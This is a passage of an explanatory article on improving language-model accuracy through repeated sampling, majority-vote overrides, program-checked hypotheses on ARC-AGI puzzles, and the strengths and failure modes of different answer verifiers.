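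On SWE-bench Lite, a problem counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the software project's tests. With tests to check the answers, repeated sampling could save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. However, a programmer facing a new bug may not have such tests.

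### Closing most of the gap in 2026

Later systems capture more of the possible gain from sampling. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software issues. One attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, and eight attempts included a correct solution for 79.0%. Their selector reached 76.4%, capturing 78% of the possible gain over one attempt, without access to the hidden tests that decide the score. It used model calls to critique the candidates and reject weak ones, then compared the rest in pairs and chose the overall winner.

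Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a fixed set of candidates from Qwen3.6-27B and gave the selector, the model that compared them, more material from the software project. The share of the possible gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

### Overriding the majority vote

Another option is to keep the vote as the default and replace its answer only when there is good evidence against it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call any such replacement an override. A rescue is an override that turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression is one that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing, so with R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by

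(R − D) / N

They tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 recent competition mathematics questions. Each case started with a vote over 16 responses, followed by eight further attempts of one kind. If enough of the eight agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote. The further attempts were more reasoning by the same model, programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran, or reasoning by a different model, called a helper. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the helper results averaged over three pairs of models:

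| Source of the eight attempts | 5 must agree | 6 must agree | 7 must agree | All 8 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses supported the same wrong answer 31% of the time, and in most other cases they did not agree on any answer. This is expected because all 24 responses are sampled from the same probability distribution.

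When five programs had to agree, they produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six removed all the regressions and reduced rescues by only 0.22 per 100. Running the code seems to matter, since in a separate small test with one model, executing its programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output led to no overrides. But a program that runs can still solve the wrong problem, such as by using the wrong base.

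The large gains from a more accurate helper are less useful than they look, because the helper could have answered the question itself. The weakest model scored 69.6% on its own and about 83.6% with Qwen3-30B as its helper. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B responses, without the weaker model, scored 84.0%.

Choosing better among the original 16 responses would not have been enough either, because when the vote was wrong, the right answer was among them only 43% of the time. In the other cases, a method has to produce a new answer.

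### Testing hypotheses on the examples

An ARC-AGI puzzle comes with a partial check, because any proposed rule has to reproduce the example grids. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built a system around this, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode off. It works in four stages:

1. Five copies of the model, called explorers, study the examples separately and summarise the patterns they find.
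2. Five more copies each read all the summaries and write a Python function that turns an input grid into an output grid.
3. The system runs each function on the example inputs and counts how many outputs it reproduces exactly. If a function gets at least half of them right but not all, the model has one chance to revise it.
4. The system ranks the functions, merges those that predict the same test grid, and submits the top two predictions. The puzzle counts as solved if either is right.

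In a more flexible version, a copy whose function keeps failing can start two new explorers and tell them which ideas it has ruled out. These are the results on 400 public puzzles:

| Method | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, one attempt | 15.50% | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, one attempt | 30.00% | $0.004 |
| Explorers and programs, two attempts | 57.50% | $0.25 |
| The same with renewed exploration, two attempts | 67.25% | $0.62 |

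The second attempt explains little of the gain, since the simpler system solved 54.75% with one attempt. But the checking system used about 60 times as much computation as a single written answer, and the comparison does not include a vote using the same amount, so the results do not separate the benefit of checking from that of extra computation. The researchers also chose the system's settings using the same 400 puzzles. Leading models now score far higher on ARC-AGI-1, so the system is mainly of interest for how it works.

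Its main limit was a shortage of correct hypotheses. Ranking programs by their score on the examples did about 95% as well as a perfect choice among the five would have. The simpler system solved at most 45.5% of the puzzles with one explorer, but reached 52.75% with two. This is consistent with variety being useful when answers can be checked, although additional explorers also add computation.

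### How a program can fit every example and still be wrong

One puzzle has five examples in which the solver must add a border around nested coloured shapes. Two different rules give the right thickness in all five:

- The shape rule uses the innermost shape. If it is a square, the thickness equals its side. If it is a rectangle, the thickness is its shorter side minus 1.
- The number rule takes the larger of two numbers, the gap between the shapes and the difference between their colour codes. A single cell always gets a thickness of 1.

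| Grid | Innermost shape | Shape rule | Number rule | Correct thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4 × 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Example 2 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Example 4 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Example 5 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 × 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

All five programs from the simpler system used the number rule, so they passed every example but drew the test border one cell too thick. In the more flexible version, four of the five programs made the same mistake. For the fifth, the model prompted new explorers to check whether the shape of the inner region mattered, and they found the shape rule. A vote would have rejected the fifth program's answer four to one, but merging identical predictions left only two candidates, so the system submitted both.

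With renewed exploration, about 66% of the attempts to write a program produced one that fitted every example, but only 56% of the attempts were right on the test. At least one in seven programs that passed the check must therefore have encoded a wrong rule.

No finite set of examples can prevent this entirely. In the extreme case, a program could store the five example outputs and return them without containing any rule. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that checking selected points can find a counterexample but cannot certify everything between them. More examples help most when plausible rules disagree on them, as they do on the 4 × 4 square here.

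### What different verifiers need and how they fail

| Verifier | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check, such as a proof checker or a set of tests | A precise statement of what counts as right | The statement or the tests are incomplete or mistaken |
| Learned scorer | Many similar answers labelled right or wrong | Scores become less accurate on different tasks, and rare right answers lose |
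| The model judging its own answers | Only a prompt | The misunderstanding behind the answer can also affect the judgement |

A proof checker can guarantee that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but not that the statement matches the original question. Software tests give a weaker guarantee because they cover only some inputs, and they can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems failed at least one solution listed as correct, in some cases because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one.

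Even a small rate of false acceptance can limit what sampling achieves. Suppose a verifier accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. Iyengar shows that the chance of a right result after N samples on one question is

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where a = τp is the chance that a sample is right and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. With p at 5%, τ at 95% and f at 10%, a is 4.75% and s is 14.25%. Only a third of the accepted answers are right, so the success rate can never exceed 33%, although 50 samples give 92% coverage.

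The false acceptance rate also depends on the model being checked. Iyengar found that on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% from GPT-4o. A test suite that works well with one model may therefore need strengthening for a better one.

**Learned scorers.** Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained a model to score geometry solutions and tested it on 441 harder problems, most of which a reference solver had failed to solve. With 16 samples per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) was 68.9%, but a vote weighted by the scores was right on only 38.0% of problems and a plain vote on 33.6%. Doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage by 8.6 points but the weighted vote's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

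The right answer often lost because it was rare. When it appeared once among the 16, the weighted vote chose it 4.9% of the time, and the highest-scoring solution was correct 14.8% of the time. The scorer was also less accurate on the new problems. It scored a right solution above a wrong one about 82% of the time, down from 90% on problems like those in its training. The two sets of solutions came from different systems, so the new problems may not explain the whole drop.

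Solutions could reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. GPT-5.4, without being told which answers were right, judged the reasoning valid in only 12 of 195 selected solutions with correct answers. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of the faults it found concerned facts that the written description did not fully specify, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 judgements they checked.

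**Models as judges.** Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* that a model can overrate its own responses. They had models criticise and revise their own answers to mathematics questions with images. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6% but lowered the scores of all three open-weight models by 2 to 4 points. Voting raised those three models' scores by 8 to 10 points.

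Using more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent judgements is right about 85% of the time. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in a set from MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on that set, although it added 4.8 points on GPQA with 64 candidates.

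Using a model to judge candidate answers can still work well on familiar kinds of problems. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that choosing among several answers this way raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME problems and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT.

### When an unfamiliar task has no complete check

A check may rule out some wrong answers even if it cannot confirm the right one. No number in base 9 contains the digit 9, so a one-line program could reject the most common wrong answer to the apples question. It would still accept 3, the answer reached by stopping too early. Such requirements often follow directly from the rules of a new task, and someone can write them down without knowing how to solve the task.

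Checking the point on which candidates disagree can also be easier than checking complete answers. If one path writes 7 + 5 = 12 in base 9 and another writes 7 + 5 = 13, converting 13 from base 9 gives 9 + 3, or 12 in decimal, so the second path is correct. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that comparing responses helps a model locate errors.

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. It identifies claims that some candidates assert and others deny, checks a limited number of them, and uses each result to adjust the scores of every candidate that asserts or denies the claim. In an idealised case, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Checking the six claims is enough to identify the right candidate, while testing whole candidates one by one takes 60 checks for a success rate above 95%. In tests on medical images,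 the method corrected some wrong votes, but it did not help everywhere, because some checks were unreliable and some sets of candidates contained no right answer.

If even partial checks are impossible, a panel of different models may be better than one judge. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel chose among 12 answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 and beat a plain vote by 20.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on GPQA. However, both are standard benchmarks rather than unfamiliar tasks, and different models often make the same mistakes.

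Choosing a correct answer requires some information about which answers are right, and counting samples may not provide it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which a model proposes several options equally often and exactly one of them is wrong. Nearly all the samples are right, but no number of samples is enough to identify the wrong option by how often it appears. When there is no way to check answers, a user may gain more from asking a stronger model, or someone who understands the rules, than from sampling the same model again.
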